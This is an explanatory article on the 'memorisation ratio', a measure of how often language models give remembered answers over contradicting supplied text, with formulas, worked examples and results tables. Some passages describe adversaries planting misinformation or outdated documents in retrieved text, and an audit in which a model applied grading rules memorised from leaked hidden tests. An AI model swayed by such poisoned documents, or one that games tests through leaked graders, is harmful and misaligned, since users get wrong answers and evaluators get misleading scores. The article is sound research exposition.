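# Memorisation ratios: measuring when a language model answers from what it remembers and not from the text it is given

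## Two sources for one answer: training and the supplied text

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues, and it picks up facts in the process. If a user asks for the capital of France and supplies nothing else, the model answers Paris because training has set its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to produce that answer. Many systems now also supply a document with the question, such as a web page, a contract or a patient's record. The answer can then come from the document or from training, and the two sometimes disagree. The memorisation ratio measures how often the model gives the answer from training when they disagree.

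Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and holds in its weights, which are also called parameters. Contextual knowledge is the information in the text or image supplied with the question. Parametric knowledge is often called "memory", and saying that a model "remembers" an answer means only that it produces the answer without using supplied text or images.

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, trained Google's T5 models to answer factual questions from the question alone. They called this closed-book question answering because the model, like a student in a closed-book exam, must learn the material beforehand. In open-book question answering, the model also has text to consult. On WebQuestions, a set of questions from web searches, the best T5 model, with around 11 billion parameters, scored 42.8 per cent, against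 42.4 for a strong system that looked up its answers. On another set, Natural Questions, it scored 35.2 against the same system's 41.5. But Roberts and colleagues also noted that nobody could directly update or remove a fact stored in the weights, and that the models produced realistic-looking answers when uncertain.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the standard remedy. A system fetches documents that seem relevant to the question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version that drew on Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words. A retriever turned the question and every passage into lists of numbers and picked the passages, typically five or ten, whose numbers best matched the question's. A generator then read the question together with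 each passage, and the system combined the resulting probabilities into one answer. The operator can update such a system by replacing the collection with a newer one, without changing the model.

Without retraining, a model keeps the old facts in its weights, and they continue to affect what it writes. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8 per cent of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. It may have pieced some of those answers together from clues in the passages, but the rest presumably came from training.

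### Making the two sources disagree

When training and the supplied text agree, a correct open-book answer therefore does not show which one it came from. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied this with nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is entirely public, so they could sort questions by whether that text contained the answer. Supplying a passage with the answer in it helped a great deal. One model with 2.2 billion parameters went from 25 to 50 per cent correct on the Natural Questions items whose answers its training text contained. Even with such a passage, the models did better on questions whose answers had also appeared in training, so both sources were contributing.

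Making the two sources disagree can show which one an answer came from. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question about whom the US fought in the First World War. The passage supplied with the question originally said that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, and the model answered Germany. Longpre and colleagues then replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in the passage and asked again, and the model still answered Germany. Since the passage no longer supported that answer, it must have come from the model's weights.

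This is a knowledge conflict, in which the supplied evidence supports a different answer from the one the model remembers. Germany is the original answer and Taiwan is the substitute answer. Over many such items, the memorisation ratio is the share of original answers among the responses that match either the original or the substitute answer.

### Three kinds of conflict

The literature uses "knowledge conflict" more loosely than this. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey of the field, distinguish three cases:

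- **Context-memory conflict**: the supplied text contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, as in the Taiwan example.
- **Inter-context conflict**: two pieces of supplied text contradict each other.
- **Intra-memory conflict**: the model's own parametric knowledge is inconsistent, so that it answers the same question differently when the wording changes.

The memorisation ratio measures only context-memory conflict, and "knowledge conflict" here refers to that kind unless qualified. Either of the other two kinds can still distort the test.

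*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) lists six forms of disagreement between documents: misinformation, inference, time, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. It also found that models consistently favour whichever evidence comes earlier. If a tester supplied two contradictory passages, an answer that matched the model's memory might therefore reflect the order of the passages, which can't happen with a single passage.

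The word "memory" can also mislead. Developers use it for the notes that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps, often keeps from one session to the next. These notes reach the model as text in its prompt, so they are contextual knowledge. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats a clash between an agent's notes and its stored procedures as inter-context conflict, which does not involve the model's weights.

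Intra-memory conflict usually starts in the training data, which may contain several incompatible versions of a fact. A tester has less control over it than over context-memory conflict, in which the supplied text clashes with what the model remembers. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) notes that additional context gives some control over context-memory conflict. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, separates static facts, which have one correct version, from temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, which depend on the viewpoint. She expects temporal and disputable facts to produce the inconsistency. This is a problem for the memorisation ratio, which assumes one remembered answer per question. If a model alternates between two answers before it is given any document, it is unclear which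 of them the document is supposed to replace.

### Why the desirable value depends on the use

The most common reason to measure memorisation is that facts go out of date. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of Argentina, men's football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model whose training ended before that match will have learned that Argentina are the champions, and one sentence in the prompt ought to be enough to correct it. Errors of this type can be harmful in fields such as law and medicine. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) mentions the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies, and the withdrawal of routine beta-blockers for some heart-attack patients. If a model keeps giving its old answers in cases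 like these, attaching the current ruling or guideline achieves little.

A similar problem can arise with private documents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists internal documents and proprietary code among the things a general-purpose model does not know well. The model will often have no remembered answer about a particular company, but it might still answer from what it remembers of common practice when the company does something different. For example, an employee might attach a contract and ask how much notice they must give to resign, and the model might give the usual notice period it learned in training instead of the one in the contract.

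A low memorisation ratio is desirable in both situations, but undesirable when the supplied text is false. In May 2024 a search engine advised its users to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Pham Van and Tran (2026) recount the episode in *Don't Pick a Winner* and note that both answers were faithful to the retrieved pages, which were a joke in a forum thread and a satirical article. Nobody had written those pages to fool a language model, but Xu and colleagues describe adversaries who insert misinformation into the web pages a system retrieves, or into the conversation itself. A model that sticks to what it remembers is safer against them, provided that what it remembers is true.

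*HealthContradict* (2025), a test built on biomedical questions, measures each failure separately. "Over-reliance on parametric knowledge" is the share of the questions a model gets wrong unaided that it still gets wrong with a correct document. "Vulnerability to misleading context" is the share of the questions it gets right unaided that it gets wrong after reading an incorrect document. The memorisation ratio does not separate these failures because its formula does not account for which source is true. In the Taiwan example the passage is false, so a model that answers Taiwan could be described either as using the supplied text correctly or as being misled by it.

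Following correct documents and resisting outdated ones need separate tests, because a model can do well at one and badly at the other. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy, and for each question prepared one up-to-date and one outdated document. Four open models followed the up-to-date document in 97 to 100 per cent of trials. But when given the outdated document, with no instruction to trust it, Llama abandoned 30 per cent of the answers it had given correctly without a document, and Qwen abandoned 37 per cent (both are families of open models). Both figures rose when the prompt told the model to follow the document. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing a single outdated document. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the models lack "selective trust", which seems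 right, because the same readiness to follow a document produced both sets of results.

One might hope for a compromise setting that works everywhere. Pham Van and Tran show why there is none. Suppose a system scores +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer, and let π be the share of documents that are right. For any policy fixed in advance, the expected score is

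S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0),

where S(1) is its score when every document is right and S(0) its score when every document is wrong. This is a straight line in π. A system that always repeats the document scores 2π − 1, so it does perfectly at one end and disastrously at the other. A system that always answers from memory has a flat line, at whatever its closed-book score happens to be. Which is better depends on where the lines cross. In Pham Van and Tran's tests, a Qwen model working from memory was right on 43.4 per cent of questions and wrong on 44.6 per cent, for a score of about −0.01. On those figures, always repeating the document wins as soon as roughly half the documents are right. For a better-informed model the crossing point would be higher.

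Actual systems are less extreme than these two, but the pattern holds. On a scale from −100 to 100, the methods that followed the context, or left the choice to the model, scored between 64 and 72 with right contexts and between −57 and −74 with wrong ones. Two methods that put memory first avoided the heavy losses but scored only 40 and 1 when the context was right. So we can't judge whether a memorisation ratio of, say, 20 per cent is good or bad without some idea of how reliable the documents will be in the intended use. A law firm that supplies its own verified files should want a ratio near zero, but a ratio that low is probably wrong for a system that searches the open web.

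Longpre and colleagues mostly took the first view. They regarded the substitute answer as the ideal response because a reader should report what the passage states. They made an exception for substitutes that made no sense. In one experiment they swapped the answer for something of the wrong type, so that the United Nations, instead of Saint Peter, guarded the gates of heaven. They wrote that a model may have good reason to doubt the passage in such cases.

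### Memorised facts and memorised text

"Memorisation" has another, probably more common, meaning in work on privacy and copyright, where a model has memorised a text if it can reproduce the wording. In the usual test, which *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a 100-token passage from the training data and check whether it generates the other 50.

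The memorisation ratio does not test whether a model can recite its training text. A model can learn that the US fought Germany without being able to recite any sentence that states it. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the ability to recite "verbatim memorisation" and the ability to answer questions about the content "factual memorisation", and reports that models very often learn facts without memorising any document that contains them. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses "memorisation" only for remembering the exact sentence, and classes knowing that Paris is the capital of France as knowledge. By that definition, the memorisation ratio is misnamed. The ratio concerns only factual memorisation, so a high value is not evidence that a model will leak its training text.

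A related problem is that test questions leak into training data, which lets a model score well by recall. This leakage has become severe in some recent models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models (models that have had only the initial round of training) a test question, let them keep generating text after it, and checked whether they wrote out other questions from the same test. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with the reference solutions, and 85 per cent of the questions in OpenBookQA with their answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 per cent of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. Such leakage inflates scores on unaltered questions. The memorisation ratio is used to test whether a model gives up a remembered answer when the supplied text has been altered to contradict it, regardless of how the model learned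 that answer.

What a model remembers from leaked material can still conflict with the text it is given. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit of the model Kimi K3.1 on programming tasks. In 23 per cent of its attempts, the model stated grading rules that existed only in the hidden tests. When the auditors edited a task file to contradict one of those rules, the model kept applying the old rule.

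## The formula and its first use

Longpre and colleagues tested the reader, the part of a retrieval system that answers from the retrieved passages. They had trained their main reader, a T5 model, on questions paired with an ordinary retriever's top result, which did not always contain the answer. In the test, they bypassed the retriever and gave the reader either a passage that contained the answer or an altered copy of that passage, so poor retrieval during the test could not explain a wrong response.

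The questions came from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, and NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news stories, whose answers tend to change over time.

### The procedure

The test has six steps:

1. Select questions whose answer is a named entity. Longpre and colleagues used a language-processing program, SpaCy, to find answers that were a person, date, number, organisation or location, and dropped all other questions.
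2. Ask each question with the unaltered passage, and keep it only if the model answers correctly. The scoring rule was exact match, which accepts a response only if it equals the reference answer after light normalisation, such as ignoring capital letters. The questions that survive are the eligible items.
3. Replace the answer with a different entity everywhere it occurs in the passage, which is known as entity substitution. In the main experiment the replacement was a random answer of the same type from the same dataset, so a person replaced a person and a date replaced a date.
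4. Ask the question again with the altered passage.
5. Sort the responses into original answers, substitute answers and other answers, which match neither.
6. Divide the number of original answers by the number of original and substitute answers together.

If p_o is the share of responses that give the original answer and p_s the share that give the substitute, the memorisation ratio is

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

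Raw counts give the same result as shares, because the total number of responses cancels out. If a model never gives either answer, the ratio is undefined.

The second step removes questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. But it is a weak check on memory, because the model is given the passage and may have taken the answer from it.

### What the ratio leaves out

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, quote one of Longpre and colleagues' results together with its components. Given altered passages, the T5 reader produced the original answer in 17 per cent of responses and the substitute in 47 per cent, so

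M_R = 17 / (17 + 47) = 17 / 64 ≈ 27 per cent.

The formula leaves out the remaining 36 per cent of responses, which were other answers. The retention rate is p_o alone, the share of responses that kept the original answer, here 17 per cent. Coverage is p_o + p_s, the share of responses that the ratio counts, here 64 per cent. The memorisation ratio is the retention rate divided by coverage, here 27 per cent. It is correct to report either the retention rate or the ratio, provided the reader knows that the ratio excludes more than a third of the responses.

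Because coverage cannot exceed 100 per cent, the ratio is never lower than the retention rate. How much higher it is depends on how often the model gives the substitute. A retention rate of 17 per cent gives a ratio of 17 per cent if every other response is the substitute, and 100 per cent if the model never gives the substitute.

The scoring rule matters for the same reason. If a more lenient scorer counted the 36 per cent of other answers as rewordings of the substitute answer, the ratio would fall to 17 per cent. If it counted them all as rewordings of the original answer, the ratio would rise to 53 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but Longpre and colleagues found both kinds of rewording when they read a sample of them.

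Chen and colleagues also ran the test themselves on two newer systems, Lewis and colleagues' RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD). FiD is a reader built on T5 that combines several passages before it answers. The researchers altered every supplied passage that mentioned the answer. The table gives some of their results on Natural Questions. The values for coverage and other answers are calculated from their figures. All numbers are percentages except the passage counts.

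| Reader | Passages per question (training / test) | Original (retention rate) | Substitute | Other | Coverage | M_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, from Longpre and colleagues | 1 / 1 | 17 | 47 | 36 | 64 | 27 |
| FiD | 1 / 1 | 10.1 | 61.1 | 28.8 | 71.2 | 14.1 |
| RAG | 5 / 1 | 10.3 | 65.9 | 23.8 | 76.2 | 13.5 |
| FiD | 5 / 1 | 3.0 | 69.5 | 27.5 | 72.5 | 4.2 |
| FiD | 5 / 5 | 2.7 | 53.1 | 44.2 | 55.8 | 4.8 |

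In the last two rows, the retention rate and the ratio move in opposite directions. When the FiD reader received five altered passages instead of one, it gave the original answer slightly less often, but its ratio rose because substitute answers fell by 16 percentage points. The main change was that the model gave more answers that were neither the original nor the substitute. Someone who saw only the ratio might conclude instead that the extra passages had made the model rely more on memory.

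These differences are small, and we should not read much into any one of them. Chen and colleagues point out that each row has its own set of questions, because the filter keeps only those that the system answered correctly. On Natural Questions, the filter and the restriction to entity answers together removed roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the examples. Two systems' ratios can therefore differ partly because the systems were tested on different questions.

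Longpre and colleagues' second type of reader was extractive, meaning that it could answer only by selecting a stretch of the passage. The substitution had removed the original answer from the passage, so this reader could hardly produce it, and its ratio fell to almost zero. But on questions that it had answered correctly before the swap, it still gave answers that were neither the original nor the substitute at least 15 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the time on NewsQA. A ratio near zero therefore does not guarantee that a model reports what the evidence states.

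### The first results

The best-known results are for the T5 reader that Longpre and colleagues trained on Natural Questions, with random substitutes of the same type. They tested it on four groups of questions:

- On the questions it had trained on, the ratio was 29.5 per cent.
- On new questions from the same dataset whose answers had occurred somewhere in the training set, it was 27.1 per cent. The 17 and 47 per cent above presumably belong to this group.
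- On new questions whose answers had not occurred in the training set, it was 1.5 per cent.
- On NewsQA, which this reader had not trained on, it was 9.3 per cent.

A second T5 reader, trained on NewsQA, gave the original answer far more often, in up to 75 per cent of responses. That figure is a retention rate, so the corresponding memorisation ratio must have been at least as high.

Longpre and colleagues also tested whether the conflict lowered the model's confidence, by comparing the probability that the Natural Questions reader assigned to its answer before and after the swap. On its training questions, confidence was lower after the swap in 74 per cent of cases, and in 87 per cent of the cases where it gave neither the original answer nor the substitute. This suggests that the altered passage had reduced the model's confidence in many of the responses that the ratio discards.

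These figures describe readers built in 2021 for a single task, so they are a poor guide to how a current general-purpose model would score. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar answers is of more lasting interest. The second and third groups came from the same dataset and went through the same procedure, yet one group's ratio was 18 times the other's.

One explanation is that the reader had learned certain answers during training on question-answer pairs and kept giving some of them when the passage no longer supported them. Longpre and colleagues interpret the result similarly, noting that the reader kept the original answer most often on questions that were in the training set or similar to those that were. However, the split does not show exactly what the reader had learned. An answer counted as familiar if it appeared in the training set for any question, so the reader may have remembered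 the particular fact or may just have become more likely to give certain answers.

The low figure for unfamiliar answers is harder to interpret. The reader could have followed the passage over its memory, but it could equally have had no remembered answer to override. A reader that had never learned the answer could still pass the filter by copying it from the unaltered passage. It would then copy the substitute from the altered passage, and its ratio would be zero even though its memory never conflicted with the text.

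Fouilhé and colleagues tested models without any conflicting text and found that some low ratios came from ignorance. Some small models had shown almost no memorisation on questions about who wrote a book. Without the text, GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name a single author correctly. For official languages and capital cities, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85 per cent or more of the answers, so a low ratio there would reflect a real preference for the supplied text. Longpre and colleagues did not report a closed-book test for their T5 reader, so its ratio of 1.5 per cent probably reflects both trust in the passage and ignorance, in unknown proportions.

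Neither explanation fully fits the NewsQA figure of 9.3 per cent. Longpre and colleagues had excluded any example that also appeared in the reader's training set, so training on the same questions cannot account for it. T5 may have learned some of the facts from the general web text used in its earlier training, or other details in the passage may have pointed to the original answer. The reader also answered only 21.4 per cent of unaltered NewsQA questions correctly, compared with 62.7 per cent of new Natural Questions items with familiar answers, so a much smaller share of NewsQA probably passed the filter.

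### Other quantities under the same name

Several later papers use the same formula with different letters. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, write it as f_m / (f_m + f_c), and Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, as f_m / (f_m + f_s). Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Insight Over Sight*, write it as P_K / (P_K + P_V) and apply it to images that contradict common sense. In each case the top of the fraction counts remembered answers, and the bottom adds the answers that follow the evidence. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) uses f_pk / (f_pk + f_ck) and separately reports how often the model answers "unknown", one of the responses the ratio leaves out.

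These ratios are similar in form to Longpre and colleagues', but they use different criteria for which answers to include. Longpre and colleagues included only correct answers. Xie and colleagues asked each question closed-book and accepted the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, reasoning that false beliefs are also stored in the weights.

Jin and colleagues calculated the ratio separately for cases where the model's remembered answer was correct and cases where it was wrong. On Natural Questions, ChatGPT's ratio was 18.1 per cent when the remembered answer was correct and 50.7 per cent when it was wrong. A single ratio for ChatGPT could fall anywhere between these figures, depending on how many wrong answers the test included.

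Some descriptions of the memorisation ratio actually define the retention rate. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier work by defining the ratio as the proportion of all conflict examples in which the model keeps its prior answer. That proportion is p_o, which is 17 per cent in the worked example, while the memorisation ratio is 27 per cent. The paper's appendix gives the usual formula, so this is probably just loose wording, but a reader who used the definition in the main text would calculate the retention rate. The two quantities are equal only when every response gives either the prior answer or the context's answer. This was the case for Liu and colleagues' yes-no questions, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the image in 56.4 per cent of responses and common sense in the other 43.6 per cent. Otherwise, a retention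 rate has to be divided by coverage before it can be compared with a memorisation ratio.

Du and colleagues' own experiments use a ratio for each entity. They fix a question q about an entity e, such as the capital of Slovenia, and vary only the text that precedes it. The formula becomes

M_R(q, e) = n_o / (n_o + n_s),

where n_o is the number of texts after which the model still gives the original answer, and n_s the number after which it gives the substitute. This shows which entities a model is hard to sway about, and a single overall ratio cannot do that. But the average of many such ratios is generally not the overall ratio. Suppose a model reads ten conflicting texts about each of two entities. For the first it gives one original answer, one substitute and eight other answers, so the ratio is 50 per cent. For the second it gives ten substitutes, so the ratio is zero. The average is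 25 per cent, while pooling all the responses gives 1 / 12, or about 8 per cent. Only the pooled figure is comparable with Longpre and colleagues'.

*Parameters vs. Context* (2025) replaces the counts with recall scores:

MR = ParR / (ParR + ConR).

ParR, or parameter recall, measures how consistent a response is with the model's own knowledge, and ConR, or context recall, measures how closely it follows the retrieved text. A response can score on both, so it no longer has to fall into one group. Jin and colleagues report similar scores alongside their ratios, based on the share of each answer's words that appear in the response. For ChatGPT's correct memories, these were 27.7 per cent for the remembered answer and 80.4 per cent for the conflicting one, which add up to more than 100. The recall formula then gives a ratio of 25.6 per cent, compared with 18.1 from counting answers. For its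 wrong memories, the recall formula gives 38.5 per cent, compared with 50.7 from counting. The gap between correct and wrong memories shrinks from about 33 points to 13 with no change in the model's behaviour, so the two types of ratio should not be compared with each other.

The hardest version to place comes from An, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Vision Language Models via Knowledge Conflict Mitigation*. They tested LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with additional text from a knowledge base. They report a "memorization ratio" (MR) and a "context ratio" (CR) that always satisfy

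MR + CR = 100 per cent,

but give no formula for either one. With a correct passage for every question, LLaVA had a memorisation ratio of 46.9 per cent and a context ratio of 53.1.

Longpre and colleagues' original and substitute shares would also add up to 100 per cent if other answers were excluded. The important difference is that An and colleagues did not alter the evidence. LLaVA answered 39.2 per cent of the questions correctly without a passage. For those questions, a correct passage supports the answer the model already had, so there is no conflict to measure.

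The context ratio also cannot simply be the share of responses that agree with the passage. The passages were correct and 65.5 per cent of the responses were right, well above the context ratio of 53.1. An and colleagues must have credited some right answers to memory or left some out of the calculation.

An and colleagues' results with retrieved passages raise a similar doubt. When LLaVA received the second-best search result, which seldom contained the right answer, the context ratio was still 46.8 per cent. It is often unclear what following the context would mean for these passages, whereas every altered passage in Longpre and colleagues' procedure contains a specific competing answer. An and colleagues' figures can still support comparisons within their study, such as the fall from 46.9 to 39.7 per cent when they modified LLaVA to give more weight to the text, but there is no sound way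 to compare either number with the 27.1 per cent from 2021.

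## Establishing what the model remembers

The memorisation ratio counts the original answer as remembered, which is justified only if the model could have given that answer without the document. Longpre and colleagues' filter does not establish this, because a model can pass it by copying the answer from the unaltered passage.

### Asking without the document

A closed-book question gives the model no text to copy from. Xie and colleagues put such questions to eight models and asked for supporting background with each answer. For example, a model asked who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is might name Demis Hassabis and describe how he founded and led the company. Xie and colleagues treated this account as the model's parametric memory, since the name is only the conclusion of the account. They later had ChatGPT write evidence for a different answer.

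The table gives some of their results on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from a database of facts. "Changed answer" is explained below.

| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | "Unknown" (%) | Changed answer (%) | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.8 | 48.7 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 9,544 |
| ChatGPT | 44.6 | 44.4 | 11.0 | 4.7 | 7,947 |
| Llama2-7B | 24.1 | 75.9 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 8,027 |
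| Vicuna-33B | 28.6 | 71.4 | 0.0 | 16.6 | 3,787 |

Xie and colleagues dropped the "unknown" replies, because a model that declines to answer has recalled nothing that a document could contradict. They kept the wrong answers along with the right ones. This is reasonable in principle, but it relies on models replying "unknown" when they have no answer to recall, and most of them rarely gave that reply. Llama2-7B never did, although it was right less than a quarter of the time. Some of its wrong answers were presumably false beliefs and others guesses, and a single closed-book question cannot separate them. Guessing is an even greater concern with yes-no questions. On StrategyQA, a set of such questions that need several steps of reasoning, Vicuna-7B was right 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance, and never abstained.

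Xie and colleagues then made two further checks. First, they used a program that tests whether one text implies another to confirm that each account supported its answer. Second, they showed each model its own account, asked the question again and discarded the question if the answer changed. The second check removes some unstable answers, but it has the same weakness as the original filter, because the account contains the answer and a model that guessed the first time can pass by copying its guess.

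Other researchers use different criteria. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) counts every closed-book failure as a conflict, which treats having no belief as having a false one. By that criterion, the small models that could not name a single author in Fouilhé and colleagues' test would be in conflict with every passage about who wrote a book. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) collects closed-book answers and keeps only the questions on which they conflict with the document. If the documents are accurate, all the remaining memories are false. This works for testing whether documents correct a model's errors, but it can't show how easily a document overrides a true memory.

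*Task Matters* (2025) asks the model to confirm or reject each of two candidate answers and keeps the question if the model accepts exactly one. This excludes questions where the model accepts both answers. However, it tests whether a model recognises an answer, and a model may recognise an answer it would not have produced unprompted.

### Grading memory by consistency

All these filters sort questions into remembered and not remembered. *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how firmly a model remembers each fact. It assumes that a model with a firm memory gives the same answer however the question is worded. Llama2-7B, for instance, named Mark Lowry as the singer of "Mary Did You Know" for three wordings of the question and Brandy Clark for a fourth.

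For each question Q they generated n = 7 paraphrases, put them to the model closed-book, and had another language model group matching answers into clusters c₁ to c_m. If N(c_i) is the number of answers in cluster c_i, the memory strength is

S(Q) = Σ (N(c_i) / n) · log(N(c_i) / n),

summed over the clusters. This is the negative of entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of outcomes is. Seven identical answers give a strength of 0, the maximum. Using natural logarithms, which fit the ranges that Li and colleagues report, six matching answers and one stray give

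(6/7) · log(6/7) + (1/7) · log(1/7) ≈ −0.41,

and seven different answers give about −1.95. Their "high" group runs from −0.25 to 0, so only questions with seven matching answers can enter it. Six out of seven puts a question in the "mid-high" group.

Li and colleagues then showed each model a short statement contradicting its remembered answer. In all six models, and on both question sets, the share of remembered answers rose with memory strength. GPT-4 had strong memories on Natural Questions, where it kept the remembered answer in 50.0 per cent of responses, followed the evidence in 48.0 per cent and chose "uncertain" in the rest. Its memorisation ratio was therefore 51 per cent, compared with only 14 per cent on PopQA. These results suggest that guesses among the eligible items usually lower the ratio, because a model that is guessing tends to answer inconsistently.

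A tester can use memory strength to sort one model's questions, but not to predict which of two models will have the higher memorisation ratio. Llama3.2-3B had the weakest memory on average, yet it kept its remembered answer more often than any model except GPT-4. Claude 3.5 had a strong memory but kept only 2.0 per cent of its answers on Natural Questions, and chose "uncertain" 41.6 per cent of the time.

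### Other names for the same thing

Li and colleagues' paraphrases of PopQA changed the wording around the subject's name but not the name itself. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) varied only the subject's name. They built a dataset called RedirectQA from Wikipedia redirects, which forward readers from alternative titles to the main article, such as from "NYT" to "The New York Times". It contains 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of questions, and the two questions in each pair ask for the same fact using different names for the subject.

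Across 13 models, changing the name often turned a right answer into a wrong one. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Sometimes the less standard name worked better. The model took one footballer for a baseball player when he was called José García Castro, but identified him correctly when he was called Pepillo II. Small changes in spelling or punctuation did the least harm, while aliases and abbreviations, especially initialisms, did the most. Larger models were often more consistent, but no model was perfectly consistent.

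In a pilot study, Pythia-12B answered correctly under one name and wrongly under the other in 23.7 per cent of 14,489 pairs, so a single question can give a misleading picture of what a model remembers. The counts imply that it answered 7,106 questions correctly under the standard name and failed 2,821 of those, or 40 per cent, under the alternative. Of the questions it failed under the standard name, it answered 8 per cent correctly under the alternative. Pythia-12B is an old and fairly weak model, so these rates are probably higher than a current model's.

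Pythia-12B also answered "actor" when asked about the baseball player Stan Coveleski with his surname misspelt. "Actor" may be its default answer to questions about occupations. If so, seven paraphrases could all produce "actor", and the formula would give the highest memory strength to something the model had never learned. Consistency is therefore better evidence of memory when the possible answers are varied and no single one is a natural guess.

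### What a failed question can hide

A closed-book failure does not prove that the fact is missing from the weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model, given the text that led up to it, could supply the fact by completing the sentence or answering a question. By this standard GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not recall 25 to 33 per cent.

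A model counted as remembering a fact only if it correctly answered four questions about it. Two of these reversed the usual direction, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played its first gig. This test would miss more of the facts a model remembers than a single question in the usual direction.

The result still matters for the ratio because entity substitution changes only the answer, and the rest of the passage is much like the cue that Calderon and colleagues used to bring out stored facts. A model might fail the closed-book question and then give the original answer after reading the altered passage. Reasoning similarly recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. A tester should therefore allow the same amount of reasoning in the closed-book and open-book rounds, or the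 first round will not accurately measure what the model can draw on in the second.

A model may also remember two answers to the same question. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as one chief executive succeeding another. In 4 to 10 per cent of the records where a model showed knowledge of the later holder, it still preferred the earlier one by default. Putting a date at the start of the question produced the later holder in 61 to 81 per cent of these cases.

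Suppose a tester records the earlier holder as the remembered answer and supplies a document naming the later one. If the model names the later one, the answer could have come from the document or from the model's weights. Li and colleagues guarded against this by requiring the substitute to differ from every answer the model had given to the seven paraphrases. This is sensible, but paraphrases without a date may not prompt the model to give its second answer.

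If a tester wrongly concludes that a model does not remember a fact and drops the question, the sample shrinks and becomes biased towards facts that are easy to recall. Mistaking a guess for a memory is usually worse, because the ratio then includes cases with no real conflict between the model's memory and the text. A strict filter is therefore usually safer, provided that enough questions remain.

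### Each model keeps different questions

Chen and colleagues' combined filter discarded most of Natural Questions and about 60 per cent of TriviaQA. Models remember different things, so a filter leaves each one with its own set of eligible items. Hossain and colleagues kept a record only if the model gave the later office-holder a high enough probability when prompted with a date. This filter kept 28.2 per cent of the records for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 66.1 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

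An invented example shows how this can distort a comparison. Models A and B each answer 1,000 questions correctly with the unaltered passage in view, so all 1,000 pass the original filter. Model A remembers 800 of the answers and model B remembers 200. When the altered passage contradicts a remembered answer, each model keeps that answer 30 per cent of the time and otherwise gives the substitute. When it remembers no answer, it always gives the substitute.

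| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers remembered | 800 | 200 |
| Original answers after the swap | 240 | 60 |
| Substitute answers after the swap | 760 | 940 |
| M_R with the original filter | 24% | 6% |
| M_R on remembered answers only | 30% | 30% |

Models A and B are equally likely to answer from memory instead of from the text when they have memorised an answer. With the original filter, model A appears to rely on memory four times as much as model B, but only because it has memorised more answers. Li and colleagues likewise object that a test on one fixed dataset may favour models with less knowledge.

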